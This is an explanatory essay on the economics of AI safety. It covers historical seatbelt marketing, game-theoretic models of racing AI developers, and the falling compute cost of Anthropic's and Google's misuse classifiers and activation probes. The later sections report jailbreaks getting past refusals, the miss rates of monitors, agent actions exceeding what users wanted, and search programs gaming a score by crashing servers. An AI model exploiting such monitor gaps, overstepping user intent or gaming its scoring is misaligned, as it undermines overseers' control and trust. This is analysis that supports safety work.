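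Some evidence already supported that view. In 1949 the American car maker Nash put belts in 40,000 cars, and a year later it found that only 1,000 were in use. But Ronan points out that nobody had yet made a serious effort to explain belts to the public. Many drivers thought it safer to be thrown clear of a crash, although researchers at Cornell University had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Ford also compared 81 cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them, matched by type of accident, and found about 60 per cent less injury with belts.

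Ford's 1956 models came standard with stronger door latches, a safer mirror and a steering wheel that gave way slowly on impact. Padding cost $16 extra, or $25 with belts. The company raised its advertising budget by 30 per cent to almost $22 million and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

The sales figures don't support the claim that Ford's safety campaign drove customers away. Ford's share of new car registrations rose from 27.6 per cent in 1955 to 28.4 per cent in 1956, while that of General Motors (GM), Chevrolet's parent company, stayed at 50.8 per cent. Ford sold fewer cars than the year before, but so did the industry. (Ronan's figures for the industry's decline range from about 15 to 27 per cent, so market share is the safer comparison.) Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than the company had expected. But Ford's share rose further,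 to 30.4 per cent, in 1957, after the company had gone back to advertising style and performance, so safety may have sold fewer cars than those older themes.

Demand for the belts was respectable. Ford reported that one buyer in seven ordered them in the first year, and Ronan cites another estimate of 11.2 per cent. By comparison, 4 per cent of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year and 25 per cent had ordered automatic transmission, though both cost far more than the $9 belts. McNamara told Congress that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month, and could not keep its dealers in stock. Some buyers who wanted belts may therefore have gone without.

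In late January 1956, Ford's management nevertheless ordered the advertisers to play down safety, officially because of sales. Ronan also relays claims that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would put people off driving. Much of this account comes from Ralph Nader, a prominent critic of the car industry, and it deserves more caution than the sales figures. Sources also disagree about what happened to the equipment. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) states that Ford scrapped the package the following year, but Ronan writes that Ford kept it and stopped adding to it.

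The strong form of the popular story is therefore wrong, but the campaign is poor evidence that the market would have put belts in every car. At least six out of seven Ford buyers did not order belts, and across the industry probably only 5 to 7 per cent of buyers did. Buyers also had trouble telling a good belt from a bad one. Consumers Union, an American testing organisation, tried 39 brands in 1956 and rejected 26, including belts that car makers offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. A manufacturer couldn't easily charge more for a strong belt if it looked much like a weak one.

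Fitting belts as standard would have put them in every new Ford, but the company would have needed to recover the cost. At about $5 a belt and five belts a car, fitting the 1.5 million cars it expected to sell would have cost about $37.5 million. Even if the campaign had brought in 200,000 extra sales, Ford would have needed nearly $190 in profit from each of those cars to cover the belts, unless it raised its prices.

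Volvo, which fitted seat belts as standard, introduced the three-point belt in 1959. This belt crosses the chest as well as the lap, and Volvo let competitors use the design. Arbel presents this as proof that safety can sell, since Volvo went on to become one of the world's best-known car brands. But the essay gives no sales figures, so it can't separate the belt's effect from that of Volvo's general reputation for reliability. By sharing the design, Volvo also gave up the chance to be the only company with the belt, so most of its private benefit had to come through its reputation. US law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and by Arbel's account, wearing a three-point belt took decades to become normal.

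## What competition does to the choice

A developer's private benefit from a safety measure depends partly on its rivals. If customers leave for a cheaper or faster product whenever a firm adds a safeguard, the firm loses their revenue on top of what it spends on the safeguard. And if one firm's accident would hurt the whole industry, each firm also has a stake in its rivals' safety work, which it doesn't control. A simple hypothetical game shows how these two effects combine.

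### A game with two firms

Two firms each earn $50 million a year. A safety measure would cost each of them $*c* million, and they decide at the same time whether to pay for it. A firm that skips it while its rival pays can charge less or release sooner, so it takes sales worth $*c* million from the rival. Each firm that skips it also makes an accident more likely, which adds an expected loss of $8 million to each firm and $30 million to the public.

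If both firms pay, each earns 50 − *c*. If both skip, each expects to lose 8 through its own conduct and 8 through its rival's, which leaves 34. If only one skips, it earns 50 + *c* − 8, or 42 + *c*. Its rival pays for the measure, loses sales and expects to lose another 8, which leaves 42 − 2*c*. The table shows what a firm earns when the measure costs 10.

| | Rival pays | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
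| Firm pays | 40 | 22 |
| Firm skips | 52 | 34 |

The two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 12 more by skipping the safety measure, whatever the other does, so both skip it and earn 34 each. They would have earned 40 each if neither had skipped it.

The same reasoning works for any cost *c*. A firm that skips the measure saves *c* and takes sales worth *c* from its rival, so it gains 2*c* and loses 8. It will pay unprompted only if *c* is below 4. Both firms prefer both paying to neither paying if 50 − *c* is more than 34, that is, if *c* is below 16. For society, the sales that move between the firms cancel out, and each firm that pays prevents losses of 8 + 8 + 30 = 46.

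| Cost of the measure | What each firm does | Result if both paid instead of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Pays | Both firms and society gain |
| 4 to 16 | Skips | Both firms and society gain |
| 16 to 46 | Skips | Both firms lose, but society as a whole gains |
| Above 46 | Skips | Both firms and society as a whole lose |

Between 4 and 16, the firms would welcome a rule that bound them both, but between 16 and 46 they would have good financial reasons to oppose one.

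Competition for customers explains only part of this. If skipping brought no extra sales, each firm would pay up to 8 instead of 4. Between 8 and 16, the firms would still skip, because neither counts the loss it causes the other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly divides the incentive to race in AI development into parts due to discounting of the future, the shared hazard and the contest itself.

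The result also depends on which firm customers move to. If only one firm skipped the measure and it lost sales worth half of *c* to its more careful rival, both firms would pay up to 16. Customers can move to the more careful firm when a measure makes the product more useful, as InstructGPT's training did. The dilemma is most plausible for safeguards that customers can't see or don't want.

The game also assumes that the firms are equally strong, that they choose only once, and that each firm's carelessness adds the same amount of risk. The results change considerably without these assumptions.

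### What a lead is worth

In this game, a firm could pay up to 8 if it were so far ahead that customers would stay with it anyway. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), the starting point for much of the later work, shows how a lead can allow a firm to be more cautious. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same set-up. In that set-up, each firm has a capability, which measures how quickly it could develop a transformative AI system if it took no precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows the firm down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that there is no disaster.

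A firm receives a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the firm receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the firm as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.9, the follower has 0.7, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Winning would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower and letting the leader win only 0.5, so the follower would race. To remove this incentive, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4. The follower could then win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would be worth less to it than the 0.2 it expects if the leader wins. With the leader's safety at 0.4, the probability of disaster is 60 per cent.

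In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would reduce the probability of disaster to 20 per cent, while keeping the original lead and raising enmity to 1 would increase it to 80 per cent. The lead is usually smaller when there are more firms. If each firm's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is one third with two firms and one sixth with five.

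Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also concluded that firms take more risk when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, questions the result about a firm's own capability. In the model, each firm sets its precautions once and never changes them, but the leaders of a real laboratory might become much more careful if they came to believe that their current work was dangerous. In another model, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

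A lead can also come from cheaper inputs. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. If a subsidy makes compute cheap enough for one firm, its rivals can barely compete, and it can spend so much on safety that the chance of disaster approaches zero. A smaller subsidy can raise the chance of disaster, because it may intensify the race without ending it.

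Helping a weaker firm catch up can be dangerous for the same reason. Jensen and colleagues find that when better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, a moderate subsidy does less harm if it goes to the stronger firm, because closely matched firms both cut corners. Where performance makes safety hardest to achieve, giving no subsidy is safer still. They solved the model numerically at many settings, so these results are robust patterns rather than proofs.

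These models show that a leader has room to invest more in safety but may not choose to. In the compute model the prize is fixed, so a firm no longer threatened by rivals gains nothing from better performance, whereas a real developer could still earn more from a better product. In the two-firm game, even a firm with no risk of losing customers would pay at most 8 for a measure worth 46 to society.

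### When safety and speed share the same compute

Most race models treat compute spent on safety as compute lost to speed. Jensen and colleagues let the strength of this trade-off vary. They write performance as *p* = *BX*<sup>β</sup>, where *X* is the compute spent on performance, and safety as *s* = *AY*<sup>α</sup>/*p*<sup>θ</sup>, where *Y* is the compute spent on safety. Here *s* is the odds that a firm does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 per cent chance. The exponent *θ* sets how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves, so a high *θ* corresponds to a large safety tax.

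Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a firm doubles both kinds of spending. Its safety is multiplied by 2 to the power (α − *θ*β). With α and β both at 0.5 and *θ* at 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 improve to 10.7 to 1. With *θ* at 1.5, they worsen to 7.6 to 1, because the firm's extra performance creates more danger than its extra safety work removes. Safety improves when *θ* is below α/β, which is 1 here, and worsens when *θ* is above it. Firms can also change how they divide their compute, but Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold for identical firms once both have adjusted to the new price.

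Whether cheaper chips help or harm safety therefore depends on *θ*, which is hard to measure for frontier models. Reasoning training made Huang and colleagues' test model less safe, which is the kind of effect a high *θ* represents. But *θ* can be negative if only safe systems perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were fast but unsafe.

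The number of firms also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe.

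Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on catastrophic risk depends on how many firms there are. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the risk because there is money for both safety and development. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources increase the risk. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

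These findings apply best to measures such as monitoring, which uses chips that could otherwise train models. They apply less well to InstructGPT's training, which took little compute, or to a method that outside researchers develop and publish. Money can also come from investors who would not otherwise have funded the developer, in which case more safety need not slow development.

### When a disaster would ruin every firm

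Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that firms won't necessarily slow down to avoid a disaster that would destroy them too, if each firm would suffer the same disaster whether it or its rival caused it.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the first firm to deploy AGI gains 100 if all goes well and the other gets nothing. Deployment carries a 40 per cent chance of ruin, in which case each firm loses 200. Deploying first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −80, because the firm faces the same risk of ruin with no chance of the prize. The firm therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose.

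Deploying beats waiting by 60 whether the loss from ruin is 200 or 2,000, because that loss appears in both options and cancels out. The size of the loss does affect whether the race is worth having. Once it exceeds 150, deploying first has a negative expected value, but firms still do it. Tan calls this the "suicide region", and it grows as the potential disaster gets worse.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, above a critical number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Asked why, Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing," according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A firm that drops out is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes, so it may as well try to win.

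This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If the firm's waiting led the rival to wait too, the firm would compare −20 with 0 and hold back. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as given because the race is already under way. Tan contrasts this with Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who looked at the choice before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

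The cancellation also requires that the firm's own choice not change the total risk. In the two-firm game, the 8 a firm loses through its rival's carelessness cancels out in the same way, but the 8 it loses through its own carelessness does not. A developer that could deploy more safely than its rival, or whose system would add a separate risk, would still have some reason to be careful. Tan also assumes that the second firm gets almost nothing, which is a strong assumption because later entrants can learn from a leader.

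Tan proposes two ways to close the region. The first is to make a firm liable for twice the cost of ruin to one firm, which in a two-player game is the full cost to both. No court could collect after a disaster that destroyed everyone, but Tan expects liability for smaller disasters to discourage risky deployment in general, because a firm can't tell beforehand how large a failure would be. The second is to share the prize. In the example above, if the firms agreed to split the 100 equally, each would expect −50 whoever deployed, and neither would gain by hurrying.

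### Promises, penalties and repeated dealings

In the original two-firm game, when the safety measure costs 10, one firm's promise to pay for it doesn't lead its rival to do the same, because the rival still earns 12 more by skipping it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, by contrast, that if a firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its rivals slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

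A small change to the two-firm game shows how a promise can work. Suppose an accident becomes likely as soon as either firm skips the safety measure, so that one firm skipping costs each firm 16 and the second skipping adds nothing to that loss. If the measure costs 6, a firm earns 44 when both pay for it, 40 when it skips alone, 34 when both skip and 22 when it pays alone. Each firm now wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Both paying and both skipping are therefore stable outcomes, and a believable promise could move the firms to the better one, where both pay.

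Much of the disagreement over AI races is about which of these games is closer to reality. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is the better choice whatever the opponent does. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the rewards and overlook that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

For a promise to be believable, breaking it must bring a penalty. In the original game, a penalty of more than 12 would be enough for a measure that costs 10. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies pledges backed by penalties in a simulated race. In each round, a firm either follows safety precautions, at some cost, or ignores them and advances faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). The winner takes a large prize, but a winner that ignored the precautions may suffer a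 disaster and lose everything.

At that speed, two reckless firms win prizes at 1.5 times the rate of two careful ones if no disaster occurs. Recklessness is therefore better for the firms as a group if the probability of disaster is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, careful behaviour spreads without help. Between those figures, the firms would be better off if all were careful, but recklessness takes over as firms copy the more successful ones.

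Han and colleagues then let pairs of firms agree to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and either the other firm or an outside institution slows down a firm that breaks it. A firm that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but firms that would have taken precautions with a fellow signatory skip them when dealing with it, so refusing brings no advantage over them. In the simulations, these pledges made firms more careful when the probability of disaster was in the middle range and left them free to take risks when it was low. Punishing all reckless firms, whether or not they had signed, also suppressed risk-taking in the low range, where taking risks benefited the firms as a group.

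The pledges worked less well when punishing a cheat harmed the punisher a lot relative to its effect, and some firms then signed and cheated. Only signing is voluntary, so the pledges offer little support for relying on promises that a company can rewrite whenever it likes.

The claim that risk-taking is desirable in the low range needs more caution, because Han and colleagues count only the firms' gains and losses, and a disaster harms only the firm that caused it. If they had included a large loss to the public, such as the loss of 30 in the two-firm game, careful behaviour would have been desirable at lower probabilities of disaster too. *IAEA Solution* (2022) criticises an earlier version of this approach for not modelling the participants' strategic choices. The simulated firms copy successful strategies, whereas a company with a legal department would probably work out the consequences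 of a pledge before signing it.

Firms that meet repeatedly can punish each other without a formal agreement. Suppose both firms in the original game pay 10 each year, and each will stop paying permanently once the other skips a payment. A firm that cheats gains an extra 12 in the first year and loses 6 in every later year. Let *δ* be the value a firm places today on a dollar of next year's profit, allowing for the chance that the contest ends before then. The firm keeps paying if 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 12, so *δ* must be at least two thirds. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years, *δ* must be at least 0.82. For a measure that costs 15, the threshold is 0.96 even with detection after one year, because the firms gain so little from cooperating.

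This calculation leaves out the possibility that cheating brings a lasting lead. *IAEA Solution* makes the same criticism of repeated-game models of arms races, in which stocks of weapons or knowledge don't carry over from one period to the next. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that keep whatever capability they have built and choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold also advances steadily. Whenever the more advanced firm is above this threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits.

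When risk is low, the only stable outcome in the main analysis is a race at full speed. When risk is intermediate, racing and pacing (in which firms hold back to let safety catch up) are both stable. When risk is high, only pacing is stable. Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety advances at half the full racing speed. The firms then earn more in the long run by pacing if racing carries a risk of disaster above about 10 per cent a year. But they may still get stuck in a race, since in the intermediate range each will race if it expects the other to.

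Fudenberg and Koh also don't assume that speed and safety compete for resources. In their model, safety research advances at a rate the firms don't control, and the danger comes from firms advancing faster than that research. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain a possible outcome even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Competition can therefore be dangerous even if safety work takes no resources away from speed.

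Pacing is harder to sustain when a developer can build up capability in secret before releasing it, because it can gain a larger lead before its rival reacts. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), looks at firms that can stop for good. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, there is a limit to how far the race can go, but if they find out slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome.

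Firms that distrust each other can race to disaster even when neither is a fanatic, because each thinks it fairly likely that its rival is one and will never stop. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Very fast detection removes this problem. The chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

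### People in a simulated race

Direct evidence of how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

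The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices | Average earnings if both always chose Safe | Average earnings if both always chose Unsafe |
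|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

The earnings are calculated from the rules and the expected length of nine rounds. In the 10 per cent group, two reckless players could expect to earn slightly more than two careful ones, so they faced no real dilemma. In the other groups, two reckless players could expect to earn much less, yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that a little recklessness could pay well. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice won the whole prize at a risk of at most 10 per cent, raising expected earnings to at least 99.

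Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that a maximum risk of 90 per cent would produce safer choices than one of 60 per cent, but they detected no difference. A participant's general willingness to gamble did not predict Unsafe choices either. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others.

The researchers then searched for other patterns, and findings from this kind of search are more tentative. The clearest pattern was imitation of the opponent. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round, after allowing for the level of risk, the player's own last choice and the positions in the race. This fits the idea that a firm's restraint depends on what it expects from its rivals. But a player's choices depend on the whole history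 of the game, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent's last move.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result was statistically significant only when Fernández Domingos and Han also controlled for the player's first move. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

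The experiment also included harm only to the winner, so it could not test whether people would take risks at the public's expense. And because every participant had a rival, it could not distinguish the effect of competition on recklessness from that of the higher pay for each Unsafe round.

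## How engineering lowers the cost

The argument for mandates also assumes, as its fourth premise, that safety costs will not fall fast enough to remove the problem. Anthropic's filter against weapons misuse is the best-documented test of that premise. The company's estimate of the extra compute the filter needs fell from 23.7 per cent to roughly 1 per cent in about a year.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

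Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a second line of defence at Anthropic. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if it looks harmful. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted topics. Staff can therefore adapt the classifiers to a new danger by rewriting the list, without labelling thousands of examples by hand.

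The prototype was hard to break but impractical. It refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, and its classifiers were as large as the model they guarded. For the next version, the researchers used a smaller model for the classifiers, lengthened the list of harmless topics and adjusted the score at which the classifiers block an exchange. This version, which covered only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent in automated tests. It increased the compute needed to serve the model by 23.7 per cent and the share of traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points.

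Neither figure is very firm. The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic's accompanying announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), notes that it was not statistically significant. The compute figure is an estimate, and the researchers assumed an efficient set-up. Wider coverage also increased refusals. When the researchers used the improved methods against biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the filter wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic.

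Sharma and colleagues considered the costs of the chemical-weapons version low enough to deploy it. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

### A cheap check before a costly one

The second generation saves most of its compute by keeping the costly classifier away from ordinary traffic. A cheap check looks at every exchange, and the costly one looks only at those the cheap check flags:

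average cost = first check + (share flagged × second check)

Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the filter's separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together. This made the filter harder to fool but raised its compute by half. They then put a smaller classifier in front of an updated version of the combined one, at about a third of the compute, and sent on only the tenth of traffic that the smaller one flagged.

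In the final system, a linear probe does the first check. As a model generates text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by a set of learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange seems. This adds little computation because the model already computes the activations. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights, which needs about 377,000 operations for each word or piece of a word. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

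| System | Share sent to a second check | Compute (older filter = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filter, rebuilt | No second check | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | No second check | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | About 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

These figures fit the formula. In the system with two classifiers, the small one uses about 77 per cent of the compute, or 21.4 of the 27.8 units. The large classifier uses the other 6.4 units to read a tenth of the traffic, so it would use about 64 to read all of it. If a probe that uses almost no compute replaces the small classifier and passes on 5.5 per cent of the traffic, the average is 0.055 × 64, or 3.5 units. If 100 units correspond to the original overhead of 23.7 per cent, 3.5 units are an overhead of 0.8 per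 cent, close to the 1 per cent that Anthropic reports.

In the same figures, newer models and better software cut the cost of the large classifier from 150 to about 64. (Cunningham and colleagues describe this step as a threefold cut, which would bring the cost to 50 and put the final system closer to 2.8 than 3.5.) Adding the small classifier more than halved the cost again, and replacing the small classifier with the probe cut the remaining cost by a factor of eight.

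The filter adds a larger percentage to the running cost of a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the 1 per cent figure, which is at the low end of the range, for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large and expensive model. The same filter would add about 5 per cent on a model that cost a fifth as much to run. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that classifiers against biological weapons come close to 5 per cent of total inference costs for some Anthropic models and cut into the company's margins. He may have been describing an earlier version or a cheaper model.

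Compared like for like, the final system refuses about a third less often than the older filter. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt that filter and ran it on live traffic, where it refused 0.073 per cent, against 0.05 per cent for the final system. Anthropic describes the drop as 87 per cent, measured against the original rate of 0.38 per cent. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems just before it. Its rate comes from a month-long trial in December 2025 on traffic to another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

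Frequent false flags from the probe are acceptable because a flag leads to a closer look and only rarely to a refusal. The probe flagged about 110 exchanges for every one that the system refused.

Cheaper checking doesn't seem to have weakened the protection. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older filter over 695,000 queries, and one in the final system over 198,000. At the older rate, they would have found about four in the final system. The sample is small, though, and the two tests used different questions and rewards. Experts outside the paid programme also defeated the version with two classifiers, though it took a lot of effort. Anthropic's own researchers produced the cost figures and the test results.

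### Filters at Google and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has adopted a similar design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that using a comparably capable model to check every interaction could double the cost of serving the original model. Their probes detect requests for help with hacking at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model. They also tried a probe that passed uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone on a weighted measure, but the margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude that the two were about equally accurate. The combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, Flash must have checked only about 2 per cent of the requests.

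Google now uses probes in the public versions of Gemini. This is the clearest sign that developers are more likely to adopt a filter when it costs little. Kramár and colleagues cite Anthropic's work as evidence that probes are cost-effective, and they wrote their paper partly as a guide for other developers.

OpenAI, by contrast, adopted a compute-intensive check without waiting for one that used less compute. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model that reasons through the company's written safety policies before it labels content. In some launches, this reasoning took as much as 16 per cent of total compute. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and the reasoning model reviews only that.

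Anthropic, too, introduced its classifiers in mid-2025, before the 1 per cent version existed, because its tests pointed to a risk of biological misuse. Concern about misuse therefore seems to have mattered more than price for the first filters. According to Amodei, only some other companies have added classifiers, and nothing requires those companies to keep them. He worries about a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove their classifiers to save money. A cheaper filter makes that less tempting, but it is harder to find a company that added its first filter because the price fell.

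For small developers, the cost of building a filter may matter more than the cost of running it. OpenAI released versions of its reasoning model that anyone can download and use for free. A developer can give the model a new policy in plain language without retraining it. OpenAI warns that the model needs a lot of computing time, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

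Probes are cheap to run, but the developer has to train one for each model it wants to guard, using that model's activations. This replaces part of the per-use cost with a fixed cost, which is easier for a company with a lot of traffic to bear.

### Reserving expensive treatment for risky actions

The same arithmetic applies more broadly to AI agents. An agent takes many actions, such as reading a file or sending a payment, and few of them could do serious damage. A developer could reserve its most expensive precautions for those few, perhaps by having several models check the action or giving it to a slower, more thoroughly tested agent. If 1 per cent of actions cost ten times as much as usual, the average cost rises by 9 per cent (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09). If 0.1 per cent cost a hundred times as much, it rises by about 10 per cent.

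Limiting costly safety measures to risky actions would weaken the competitive argument against them, since a rival would save much less by skipping them. But the developer would need a way to recognise risky actions that is cheap enough to use on every action.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a lot is at stake, whether or not anyone is doing anything wrong, and passed some of these conversations to a larger model. They say they were the first to combine probes and language models for monitoring in this way.

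Anthropic already checks agents in stages in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. In "auto mode", a classifier decides whether the agent may go ahead with an action, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic explains that because most actions pass the first stage, the system spends compute on reasoning only where needed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the mode may have a small effect on cost and speed, and cautions that the classifier may still allow some risky actions.

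The security vendor Backslash Security reports that, by Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of legitimate actions and missed 17 per cent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

Suppose that 1 per cent of all actions are risky, that a classifier makes errors at these rates, and that every flagged action gets the tenfold treatment. The classifier would correctly flag 0.83 per cent of all actions and wrongly flag another 0.40 per cent, so the overhead would be 11 per cent, compared with 9 per cent with a perfect classifier. If it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless actions, the overhead would be 52 per cent. The proposal therefore keeps the overhead low only when false alarms are rare.

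Missed actions are a more serious problem. Even if the expensive treatment worked perfectly, 17 per cent of the risky actions would never receive it, and spending a hundred times the usual amount on flagged actions, rather than ten times, would not change that.

A developer can reduce misses by lowering the score at which the classifier flags an action, but this causes more false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues tuned their probes, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, reasoning that attacks are very rare and false alarms should be too. The probe they chose for further experiments missed 42 per cent of the harmful requests in the hardest test set, while Flash alone missed 21 per cent. The weighting is defensible, but it also suits the company, because customers notice false alarms while the harm from a missed attack may fall on somebody else.

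Probes can also fail to recognise harmful requests when conditions differ from those in training. One probe of an existing type, trained only on short prompts, missed 88 per cent of the harmful requests in very long ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 3 per cent after the same kind of training. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but was 22 times as expensive, so the better design saved money.

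A developer can sometimes avoid guessing which actions are risky. Many firms let only a few employees make payments, and everyone else has to ask them. A developer could similarly let only a few heavily checked agents move money, change safety settings or start a training run. The risky actions would then be easy to find, because no other agent could take them. This works less well for dangerous information, which a model can give away in any conversation.

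An imperfect automatic check can still be an improvement on what it replaces. Hyrax, a site for software developers, describes a test by Anthropic in which people approving an agent's commands by hand stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6 per cent), while the classifier stopped 937 (89 per cent). The testers also became less careful during long sessions, a problem the classifier did not have. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that the company has made the check standard on several of its plans. It had a commercial reason to do so, since auto mode also saves users time, unlike a filter against weapons misuse.

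### Savings from automated safety research

If AI systems could do some safety research, developing safety measures might also become cheaper. Kramár and colleagues tried this with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It produced and tested about 2,500 probe designs. They estimate that the search closed about half the gap between the performance of their starting design and the best a probe could achieve. Its best design was about as accurate as the researchers' own best designs, with no statistically significant difference.

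The researchers still had to build the test environment, run a small search, work out why the results did not carry over to other data, and start again. They describe this overhead as large. In early runs on a related task, some programs scored well by crashing the servers, because the scoring treated a missing reply as a success. Late in the search for probes, the programs began to include odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the team blamed on a prompt that had asked for crazy suggestions.

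Kramár and colleagues recommend such methods for problems that researchers can reduce to one or a few numbers. A filter's accuracy can be measured this way, but researchers can't reduce to a few numbers the question of whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. Questions of that kind may account for much of the future cost of safety. The experiment shows that a machine can match skilled researchers on a narrow task, but it gives no estimate of the staff time saved.

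### Whether the total falls

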